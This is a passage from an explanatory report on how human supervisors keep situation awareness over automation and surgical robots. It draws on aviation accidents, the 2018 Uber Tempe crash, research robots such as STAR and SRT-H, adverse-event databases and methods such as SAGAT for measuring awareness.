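These and related causes produce the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been monitoring automation detect faults more slowly and take over less well than people who have been doing the task. Endsley and Kiris (1995) listed several possible reasons, including lapses in vigilance, complacency, loss of manual skill, a change in the feedback people get, and a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

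They ran an experiment to find out which mattered most. People made decisions in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and the experimenters varied how much control each person kept. When the expert system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. People who had kept more control lost less awareness.

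The people using automation lost mainly comprehension. They could still report the basic data about as well as people working by hand. This counts against boredom as the explanation, because someone who had stopped watching would have missed the data too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. This fits the well-known finding that people remember an answer better if they produced it themselves. A surgeon who chooses where each stitch goes has to think about the thickness of the tissue and the pull on the thread. If she only approves the robot's choice, she can see the same tissue without thinking about either.

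Missing feedback can make even an attentive supervisor fail. Mumaw argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that the primary job of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour. He included accidents in which the automation worked as designed. A case particularly relevant to surgery is the 2008 crash of Aeroflot-Nord Flight 821, before which the autopilot had been compensating for uneven engine thrust. The aircraft flew normally until the autopilot disengaged and the pilots had to control an imbalance that had been building up out of sight.

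A suturing robot could do the same by reaching a little further for each stitch as the bowel slips out of position. Every stitch would land on the line until the arm ran out of reach. The surgeon would not know that the arm was stretching (level 1), and so would have no basis for predicting that it was about to stop (level 3).

Mode confusion is the mistaken belief that a machine is in one operating state when it is in another. It is mostly a failure of comprehension. In slides from 2000, Endsley gave a possible example from the crash of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 150 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees is a little under 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending nearly four times as fast as they intended.

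A pilot in that position can read every digit correctly and still misunderstand what they all mean. The pilot's prediction will also be wrong, because it follows the rules of the other mode. For the suturing robot, "paused" could mean that the needle stays fixed in space or that it keeps following the tissue as the patient breathes. A surgeon who confuses the two could let a fixed needle tear the bowel wall while believing she has made the needle safe.

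### Whether more automation makes it worse

Endsley concluded from this research in 2017 that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. She called this the automation conundrum. Complacency is part of the reason, and people also have less cause to think about a task when the system does more of it. Engineers also tend to fix common faults first, so the remaining faults are rare and strange, and supervisors have had no practice with them.

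The two claims here concern how often the automation fails and how much of the task it does. Researchers have argued mostly about the second, which they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. According to this claim, a higher degree of automation should improve results while the automation works and make them worse when it fails.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of the researchers who conducted it later defended it, with other colleagues, in Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues' *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where "DOA" means degree of automation. The meta-analysis divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation counted as higher in degree if it did more within a stage or reached a later one. For each experiment,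 the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
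| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. They show the direction and consistency of the effect but not its size, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third. Awareness fell with more automation in only five of eleven experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two. One of those two was by Endsley herself, with David Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a dynamic control task.

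The clearest support came from the experiment closest to a surgical robot, in which Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm in routine and abnormal scenarios. A then-unpublished study by the same four researchers showed the largest routine benefit, the largest drop in workload and the largest loss of awareness of any study in the meta-analysis.

The trade-off looked much sharper when automation also chose actions, as a suturing robot does when it decides where the needle goes. In the six experiments that crossed from analysing information to choosing actions, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule. The participants were also students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

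#### The nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results like these apply to skilled people doing complicated work. They had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot safely use people's performance in one to predict their performance in the other. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the prediction on licensed nuclear power crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different amounts of help from a computerised procedure system. Awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

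Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The fault was in the plant, where a valve failed to close. The procedure system itself kept working, and automation that helps people manage a fault could well improve their response to it.
- The awareness questions asked which readings were important. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
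- There were eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, which may be too few to detect a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, which is half of the trade-off.

The first two complaints seem the most damaging. Someone who knows that blood pressure matters during a bowel join, but not what it is now, would fail level 1 of situation awareness. The complaint about the number of crews is weaker, because the study detected a rise in awareness with the same crews. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they saw no logical reason to dismiss null results and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory was trivially small.

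*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) returns to the first objection, arguing that researchers define failure too narrowly. In many experiments, an automated function stops or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason. In several aviation accidents, however, the automation ran as programmed but used false data from a sensor. The suturing robot fails in a similar way when it aims at an old position because blood has covered the edge. Experiments that leave out such cases test supervisors on the faults that are easiest to define.

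Most experiments also include several failures in one session, and people usually detect later failures better than the first. The results therefore probably overstate how well a surgeon would detect the first failure she encounters.

Wickens and colleagues accept that it "remains an open issue" whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. The benefit of automation in routine work is well supported. The loss when it fails is plausible enough that a manufacturer should test for it, though nobody knows how large it is for trained surgeons. The nuclear result suggests that automation can raise operators' awareness if it organises the information they need, but it is less reassuring about a robot that makes the decisions itself and then goes wrong.

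### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Although this evidence comes from driving, few accidents involving autonomous machines have left such a complete record of what both the machine and its supervisor were doing. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data and a camera that faced the operator.

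| Seconds before impact | The driving system's estimate | Signal to the operator | Operator's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Nothing detected yet | None | Moves down to the centre console |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | None | Down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between a vehicle and an unknown object; either still or travelling along the next lane | None | Down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle; first still, then travelling along the next lane | None | Down |
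| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round it | None | Down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second | None | Down, then up to the road at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Still in the path; the system begins a gradual slowdown | Audible alert | On the road |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system | | On the road |

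The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The system had tracked her for 5.6 seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

Uber had added the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to deal with the emergency during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but nothing on it required a response from her in the 19 minutes before the crash.

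Earlier in the trip, the system had alerted her that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alert, but in the emergency she had only a fifth of a second to do so. The earlier alert may also have encouraged her to assume that the car would alert her whenever she needed to take over, although the investigators did not say so.

At full braking the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. If the system had alerted the operator as soon as it classified the woman as a bicycle, she could have taken half a second to react and still stopped in time. An alert at the first detection would have given her 3.5 seconds to react. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

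The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34 per cent of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's vehicles had covered it about 50,000 times. When she looked up, she had one second to see the woman, understand that the car was not going to stop, decide what to do and act.

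The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". One crash cannot prove that automation made her complacent, because she chose to play a programme and nobody knows whether she would have done so while driving an ordinary car. But Uber relied mainly on her attention to protect against a fault that its engineers should have expected, and it did little to check that she was paying attention. Supervisors at the company rarely reviewed the camera footage. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars, after a tablet made it easier for one person to record events.

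Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during autonomous driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, assuming ideal sensors and 20 variations of the woman's movement. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

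### Several robots, and a need that keeps changing

The operator in Tempe had one vehicle to watch. With several robots, even a diligent supervisor has to look away from most of them most of the time, so perception suffers first. Suppose a surgeon oversaw four suturing robots and watched each for 5 seconds in turn. With the earlier timings, a drifting needle reaches a vessel in 5 seconds, and she needs 4 of those seconds to stop it. She can do so only if the drift begins during the first 3.5 seconds of her look at that robot or in the second before she looks. That is 4.5 seconds in every 20, so she would catch fewer than one drift in four. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the time she would need to remember what each robot had been doing.

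She could do better if she knew which robot needed her. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, started from the idea that nobody needs to know everything all the time. They interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of working with robots in search and rescue, farming, mine inspection, manufacturing and other fields. Their framework separates the awareness a person actually has from the awareness the task requires at that moment. Both rise and fall, and the mismatch can take five forms. For the suturing surgeon, they might be:

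- **Loss:** she never realises that the robot has lost the cut edge and needs her.
- **Latency:** she realises it two stitches late.
- **Incomplete awareness:** she knows that the confidence value has dropped but not why.
- **Inaccuracy:** she blames blood on the tissue when the assistant's grip has slipped, so she clears the blood and lets the robot carry on.
- **Excess:** she follows every small movement through an easy stretch and is tired when the difficult corner comes.

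All 16 interviewees agreed that the awareness they needed changed during a task. Fourteen linked this to how critical or challenging the task was, for example when a robot entered unfamiliar surroundings, and ten to how robust the robot's hardware and software were. They usually needed to know less when the robot was more autonomous. But if a robot could change its own level of autonomy, the operator had to notice the change and judge whether it was sensible. One interviewee described having to "fight for control" by switching back and forth.

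Eight interviewees said that supervising more robots would demand more awareness, although four of them were still only planning to supervise several robots. One who had done it said that keeping a single robot out of danger could "take up a lot of mental space" while the others still needed watching. Some recommended keeping a general picture of the mission rather than trying to follow each robot in detail. That seems sensible for a search team, where a robot can often wait, but less so for surgery, because a general picture of four operations would not show a needle drifting by a few millimetres.

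The interviews are better evidence of how supervisors think than of how much awareness supervisors need. Fourteen of the 16 participants worked in robotics research or engineering, so they probably understood their robots better than most users do. The only participant from surgery was a trainee who practised keyhole techniques on a physical simulator while a robot arm controlled the camera view.

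Several interviewees felt they needed less awareness as a mission went on, or when their robots kept achieving their goals. They may have been right about the missions they remembered, but complacent supervisors feel the same way, and the need for awareness can rise without any sign reaching them. In Tempe, it rose 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the radar first detected the woman. The operator had already travelled that stretch of road once that evening without incident.

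## Awareness in operating rooms and hospitals that use robots

The suturing robot in the earlier examples is hypothetical, but researchers have built robots that come close to it and tested them on animals. The robots that hospitals use on patients do much less on their own. Most of the evidence about awareness in robotic operating rooms therefore comes from surgeons who steer the robot themselves, and only some of it applies to surgeons who supervise one.

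### What clinical robots do on their own

In soft-tissue surgery, the surgeon still operates the robot. On the da Vinci, the best-known system, she controls the camera and instruments from a console (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). In September 2026 its manufacturer, Intuitive, announced European clearance for instruments that let her feel how hard they push and pull. This gives her more to perceive, but the robot still doesn't choose any movements. Medtronic's Hugo, which US surgeons first used commercially at the start of 2026 according to MedTech Dive, works the same way.

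A robot's appearance is a poor guide to how autonomous it is. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes gallbladder operations on two live pigs, with two humanoid robots at the bedside. One robot handled the instruments while the other moved the camera and held tissue aside. A senior surgeon was operating through the system from a console, although the robots looked like a surgical team.

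Some robots carry out a plan a surgeon has made. *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) lists laser eye surgery, hair transplants, knee replacement and radiosurgery, which aims beams of radiation at diseased tissue. The surgeon makes most of her decisions before the robot moves, and then has to make sure the plan fits the patient on the table.

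Even robots for the same operation divide the work differently. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* compares several robots used in joint replacement. Mako works from a CT scan, and its arm resists when the surgeon guiding the tool reaches the edge of the planned cut. ROSA combines optical tracking with a motorised arm. CORI is a handheld tool whose software limits where it can cut, and VELYS tracks the leg optically without a prior scan. A surgeon who uses two of these robots needs a separate mental model for each.

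#### Research robots that complete surgical steps

The closest real equivalent of the suturing robot is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR). According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, it sews two ends of bowel together on its own after a person approves its plan. In four pigs, it placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did, although *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* stresses that this was in a controlled setting.

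STAR also hesitated often. In live animals, it placed 66 per cent of stitches correctly at the first attempt and hesitated an average of 0.34 times per stitch, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. At that rate, it would hesitate about seven times in a join of 20 stitches, giving the surgeon plenty of reason to keep watching. A later version that hesitated only once in ten operations would be better at the task but probably harder to supervise, because the surgeon would have less reason to watch it.

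In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further by letting a robot choose its own next step. One part of the software gives instructions in words, either for the next task or to correct something that has gone wrong, and another part turns the words into movement. The robot succeeded without human help on all eight of the gallbladders it had not seen before. Its 17 tasks included identifying, clipping and cutting the bile duct and artery. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that they had focused on this part of the operation, and that separating the gallbladder from the liver is another large part.

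The gallbladders were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent, by the same calculation that gave 82 per cent for 15 surgeons out of 15.

Other teams have moved to testing on live animals. A robot at the Chinese University of Hong Kong held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels, according to the university's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025). In November 2026 Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig. Progress on heart valves is slower. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers implanted a valve in an animal by remote control but tested supervised, AI-guided positioning only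 in a phantom, a physical model of the anatomy.

#### The rabbit experiment

A recent experiment on rabbits gives the clearest picture of what a supervising surgeon might do. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a robot on the recordings, and it then operated on four other rabbits using an instrument that cuts tissue with an electric current.

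The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm before the trained software could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four survived the week of follow-up.

The surgeon placed the instruments, then handed control to the robot and could take it back at any moment. They also pressed a key to tell the robot which phase the operation had reached: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. The researchers' software for recognising the phase from the camera image agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6 per cent of steps.

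In simulation, the robot lifted the appendix safely in 81 per cent of runs when it received the correct phase, and in 31 per cent when it relied on phase-recognition software trained on video of the demonstrations. The surgeon therefore supplied comprehension that the robot lacked, and any misunderstanding by the surgeon could have caused the robot to make an error.

There was also very little time to intervene. The robot's three runs lasted 34, 17 and 15 seconds, and the current was on for 4.6, 3.0 and 3.2 seconds. The attentive surgeon in the earlier example needed 4 seconds to stop a stray needle. If she had been no faster here, she would probably have been too late to interrupt the cut in two of the three rabbits. Yee and colleagues also added a safeguard that let the current flow only if the cutting jaws were closed and several other conditions held, including a separate operator interlock.

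Robots that learn from demonstrations can also perform much worse when the tissue changes. In *SurgVIL* (2026), the most successful version of a needle-handling robot completed 19 of 20 trials on a practice pad, 14 of 20 on pig tissue and 9 of 20 on chicken breast with fake blood. Another version succeeded in 17 trials on the pad but only one on each kind of tissue. A surgeon who had only seen the robot work on a practice pad would badly misjudge how it would perform on bloody tissue.

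The table sets out what each kind of robot leaves for a person to watch.

| Robot | Used on | What it does on its own | What the person has to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci, Hugo | Patients | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | The tissue, and the arms outside the body |
| Mako | Patients | Keeps the tool within planned limits | Whether the plan still fits the bone |
| STAR | Live pigs | Sews the bowel after a person approves the plan | Whether each stitch lands where it should |
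| SRT-H | Gallbladders outside the body | Chooses and carries out a series of tasks | Whether it has chosen the right task and the right duct or artery |
| Yee and colleagues' robot | Live rabbits | Grasps, lifts and cuts the appendix | Which phase the operation has reached, and what is between the jaws |

#### Camera holders and room cleaners

*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of autonomous robotic assistants, about 70 per cent of which dealt with moving the camera while the surgeon operates. Surgeons often reported less workload, and in one study their instruments spent less time out of view.

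These robots control what the surgeon can see. If the camera follows an instrument away from a bleeding vessel, she can no longer perceive the bleeding (level 1 of awareness), however attentive she is. The studies provide little evidence about this risk because they all used phantoms, simulations or tissue outside the body. Colan and colleagues also excluded 41 of the 96 papers they assessed in full for not reporting on human factors, so engineers evidently often test these robots without measuring how they affect the surgeon.

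Outside surgery, the evidence is thinner. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes Unberath's example, a humanoid robot that cleared bottles and other leftover objects from a mock operating room, using its own sensors to plan its actions. Researchers first tried variations of the task in a digital copy of the room. A hospital would still need to know how reliably the robot works across different rooms and shifts, and what happens when it gets stuck or encounters an unfamiliar object. Its supervisor would have more time than a surgeon does, because the patient has already left.

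Unberath used the example to explain how autonomy changes the way engineers assess a robot's safety. They can judge a robot that follows a fixed plan largely by its calibration and repeatability, but if it chooses its own actions, they also have to test it across the range of conditions in which it will choose. The supervisor's task changes too, from checking one plan beforehand to judging a series of choices as the robot makes them.

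### Who sees what in a robotic operating room

At the console, the surgeon sees the surgical site magnified and in three dimensions, but she cannot clearly see the operating table, the rest of the patient, the robot's arms or her colleagues. The bedside staff can see all of these, but they follow the surgery itself on flat screens. Because nobody can see everything, team members have to tell each other what they see.

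Wong and Crowe (2023), in *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, reviewed research on what interrupts these operations and identified the surgeon's separation from the patient and team as the main contributor. Surgeons tend to become immersed in the console and block out the rest of the room, especially while they are learning and need to concentrate harder. This immersion is a milder form of the narrowed attention that led to the crash of Flight 401. It is usually useful because it shields surgeons from distractions, but it becomes a problem when something important happens outside the image.

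Collisions are the most visible result of the surgeon's reduced awareness. Wong and Crowe describe clashes between robotic arms as a common consequence, and the arms can also hit the bedside assistant or the patient. Collisions are hard to foresee from the console because each instrument pivots where it enters the body. If 10 cm of the instrument is inside and 40 cm outside, moving the tip 2 cm to the left swings the outer end 8 cm to the right. The surgeon sees only the small movement of the tip, even when her assistant can see the arm coming towards him.

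How often collisions happen probably depends on the robot and the hospital. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports collisions in 23 of 295 operations (7.8 per cent) with the Senhance system. One of the two hospitals recorded most of them, perhaps because it had more collisions or because its staff recorded them more carefully.

Bedside staff can compensate for what the surgeon misses, but the robot gives them less to do because the surgeon can control the camera and three instruments herself. People without an active role may let their attention drift or start side conversations. The robot's arms can also block the assistant's view. Assistants are often the least experienced people on the team and may hesitate to speak up. They may therefore be the least likely to watch for an arm about to hit the patient or to call out a warning, even though they are best placed to see it.

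Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, suggest that the surgeon's separation from the patient may also slow the recognition of bleeding or a perforated organ. This is plausible, but they do not give a measured delay.

#### What teams say, and what they no longer see

In an ordinary keyhole operation, a nurse can follow the surgeon's glance or outstretched hand and have the next instrument ready. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and the nurse loses many of these cues. Wong and Crowe report that teams in robotic surgery talk more than keyhole teams because they have fewer nonverbal cues.

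In robotic surgery, some pairs of team members lose more nonverbal interaction than others. In one reviewed study, nonverbal interaction occurred 66 per cent of the time between surgeon and assistant, who share the console view, and 50 per cent of the time between assistant and scrub nurse, who can see each other. It occurred only 25 per cent of the time between surgeon and scrub nurse, because the surgeon can see little of what the nurse is doing.

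Speech is an imperfect substitute. Surgeons made complete requests only 47 per cent of the time, and the team acted significantly faster when they did. The most common communication problem was that surgeons had to repeat themselves, because bedside staff had not heard clearly or did not know whom the surgeon was addressing. Directions such as "left" also cause confusion, because the surgeon and the assistant see from different positions. Referring to a part of the anatomy avoids this. Repeating an instruction back lets the surgeon correct a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it.

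Familiar teams need less of this. Requests that staff had anticipated took a fifth as long to fulfill as other requests. Hospitals can also assign someone to watch for collisions, place the console where the surgeon can see the patient, or give surgeons experience as bedside assistants.

It is less certain that the disruptions harm patients. In studies from the review, disruptions accounted for 20 per cent of operating time, and each one added 2.4 minutes. But one team found no conclusive evidence of worse outcomes, possibly because staff adapted. Some interruptions are useful, such as when a surgeon pauses to think.

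Autonomy could change what each member of a surgical team is aware of, for better and for worse. A surgeon who no longer steers every movement could look up from the console more often, but she would not be watching the needle while she did. Her colleagues may be affected more. A surgeon who steers the robot can warn them where an arm is about to go, but once the robot moves by itself, the assistant may no longer be able to find out by asking her.

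### What adverse-event reports can show

Hospitals and manufacturers report device problems to a public database run by the FDA. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used software to extract and classify 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. Surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period.

| Type of report | Number | Share |
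|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Other or not stated | 1,028 | 9.7% |

These figures are dated, since they mostly describe older surgeon-controlled robots, and surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025 alone, as Yee and colleagues noted. The category most relevant to supervisors is unintended operation of instruments, with 1,078 reports, including 52 injuries and two deaths. It covers movements that nobody commanded, but also instruments that failed to work.

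The reports cannot show how well surgeons noticed such faults. If an arm drifts and the surgeon stops it within a second, the hospital may file a malfunction report or nothing at all. If she notices too late, the result may be an injury report that describes the arm. Neither report needs to record where she was looking, what she understood or how long she took. Without a count of the faults that surgeons caught in time, nobody can use the database to calculate what share of faults they caught.

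Even the number of faults is uncertain. Hospitals that published their own experience found malfunctions in an average of 3 per cent of procedures, about six times the rate in the database. When Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed a sample of reports by hand, they found that reporters had attributed 7 per cent of deaths and 7 per cent of injuries to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. Those figures are probably too low, since people are less likely to report human error to a database about devices, and manufacturers and distributors had submitted about 98 per cent of all the reports. By contrast, Keenan and colleagues concluded from 61 US malpractice cases that most claims concerned human error. That source is also skewed, because patients who sue a surgeon have good reason to allege a mistake.

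In one reported case, an electronic component failed during heart or chest surgery, and the robot stopped with an error it could not recover from. The surgeon decided to work the camera by hand instead of switching to a conventional operation. The procedure became very long, the gas that held the patient's body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues identified inadequate training and troubleshooting, and possibly poor decisions, as contributing causes alongside the failed component, and found that such combinations were common.

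#### Newer reports

Hsieh and Huang (2025) reviewed da Vinci reports from January 2015 to June 2025, again classifying them as malfunctions, injuries or deaths. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 events in hip replacements between 2017 and 2021, and 56 per cent were hardware failures during the operation.

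Reports on robots that follow a plan are more relevant to supervision. *Spine robots' hidden costs*, in Becker's Spine Review, describes a January 2026 study of 1,346 events involving two spine robots. Precision problems made up 66 per cent of the reported complications, and surgeons abandoned the robot in 34 per cent of cases. The average delay was 58 minutes. Somebody must have noticed a problem before the robot was abandoned, but it is unclear from the figures whether they noticed before or after the robot went off target.

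Wrong cuts in bone are especially worrying because the surgeon cannot put the bone back. *Use of the VELYS Robotic‐Assisted Solution in knee arthroplasty* cites 159 US reports on that knee robot, of which 49 (31 per cent) involved inappropriate removal of bone. That was more than for other orthopaedic robots, but the comparison is unreliable because hospitals define and report these events so inconsistently. The count also does not separate possible causes that need different remedies, such as a poor plan, a tracking error or a surgeon who overlooked a warning.

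### How surgeons check a robot that follows a plan

Before a robot can follow a plan for bone surgery, it has to match the plan to the patient's body, a step called registration. For example, the robot might compare X-rays taken during the operation with an earlier CT scan to work out where each vertebra is.

Registration errors are difficult to notice because the robot can follow its plan precisely and still drill in the wrong place. If the registration is off by 3 mm and the robot follows its plan to within half a millimetre, every hole will be about 3 mm out of place. The screen may still show the drill on the planned line, since the software uses the same faulty registration to draw both. In that case, even a surgeon who perceives everything on the screen will misunderstand where the drill is.

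In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) examined how surgeons can detect registration errors. Current robots typically execute the surgical plan without independently checking that the registration is valid, so an undetected error leads directly to a misplaced instrument or implant. Cho and colleagues argue that engineers have put far more effort into making robots capable than into helping surgeons check them, although surgeons remain legally and ethically responsible for the result.

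Neither software nor people can yet do the check reliably. One automated method depended on restrictive assumptions and failed in more than 6 per cent of cases even in the application it was designed for. In earlier experiments by Cho and colleagues, people looked at different visualisations of the match between X-ray images and a three-dimensional scan for robotic spine surgery. They could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for a surgeon to depend on their judgement. A study of the pelvis produced similar results.

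This problem is more basic than complacency. The participants had been asked to look for errors, whereas a surgeon has other things to do during an operation and usually expects the registration to be right. If people miss errors when checking is their only task, telling surgeons to be more vigilant will not solve the problem. They need better evidence of whether the registration is accurate. Cho and colleagues have studied whether measures of the software's uncertainty correspond to its actual accuracy, and another group has mapped how confidence in the registration varies across the surgical field. Such a map could show a surgeon that the match is good near one vertebra and poor near the next.

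Soft tissue makes the check harder still, because a correct match can become wrong when the organ changes shape. Penza and colleagues describe a comparison of methods for aligning a scan of an organ with the partial view from a surgical camera. Methods that treat the organ as rigid worked well when it had deformed only a little but lost accuracy when it had deformed more. A bowel, which shifts with every breath, is therefore much harder to align this way than a vertebra.

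When AI recommends a plan, the surgeon usually still has to transfer it to the robot, which gives her a natural chance to question it. Cho and colleagues note that this separation preserves oversight but limits how smoothly the parts of the system work together. A manufacturer that removed the transfer to save time would also remove this check. Explanations of the AI's reasoning might help replace it, but they remain largely a concept in surgical robots.

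The movement comes last, and the surgeon has the least time to check it. Most current robots keep her involved by steadying her hand or limiting where the tool can go. Those limits also depend on registration, so a boundary meant to keep a drill 2 mm from a nerve will not protect the nerve if the robot has misplaced the whole map by 3 mm toward the nerve.

Of the 50 people Wu and colleagues interviewed, 56 per cent were quite or extremely willing to have surgery with a semi-autonomous robot. All 50 expected the surgeon to be physically present, and they wanted the surgeon to oversee the robot and intervene if necessary. They also feared that surgeons who relied too heavily on robots might lose the skill to finish an operation when one failed.

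## How a supervisor's awareness is measured

A surgeon watching a robot stitch on a screen may be following every stitch or may have stopped paying attention, so an observer cannot easily tell whether she is overseeing the robot. Researchers have to infer her awareness from her answers to questions, her eye movements, her behaviour or her response when something goes wrong.

No standard method or metric exists for measuring situation awareness, although it is a common requirement for systems under test (Mantua, 2023, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*). *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, found 38 tools for measuring it. Researchers had used 26 of them with healthcare workers, but there was little evidence that most of the 38 measured what they were supposed to.

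### Freezing the task to ask questions

The best-tested tool is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers first use a task analysis, like the one described earlier, to work out what the person needs to know, and turn those needs into questions. They then run a simulation, freeze it at a moment the participant cannot predict, and blank the screens. The participant answers the questions from memory, and the researchers compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that the questions should be relevant, clear and easy to mark right or wrong.

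Researchers still measure situation awareness in work with robots by pausing the task to ask questions. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) paused the robot and whited out the participant's headset display at three points, each time asking three questions about the surroundings and three about the robot's position, motion and intended next move.

#### A worked example

Suppose ten surgeons supervise a simulated bowel join using display A, and ten others use display B. The researchers freeze the simulation just after blood covers part of the cut edge, then question the surgeons. The last two columns show how many surgeons answered each question correctly. All the answers are invented.

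| Level | Question | Correct answer | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the robot suturing, paused or under manual control? | Suturing | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | What is the confidence value, to within 10 points? | 70 per cent | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | Is the robot aiming from a current measurement of the edge or an old one? | An old one | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | Is the blood coming from a needle hole or a vessel? | A needle hole | 9 | 7 |
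| 3 | Will the next stitch land on the marked line, too near the edge or too far from it? | Too near the edge | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | If the robot loses the edge completely, will it stop, withdraw the needle or finish the stitch from stored data? | Finish the stitch | 4 | 7 |
| | **Total out of 60** | | **46** | **46** |

Both groups scored 77 per cent, so a manufacturer with a pass mark of 75 per cent would accept either display. But the surgeons using display A answered only 7 of their 20 questions at level 3 correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing. They knew that the robot was using old data but could not predict where the needle would go next.

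*Will You Be Aware?* (2025), a study of people performing CPR in augmented reality, used a stricter scoring rule that rated a participant's awareness as poor if they failed at any one level. Its third level, however, concerned decisions instead of projection. Under a similar rule, at most three of the ten surgeons using display A could be rated as having good awareness.

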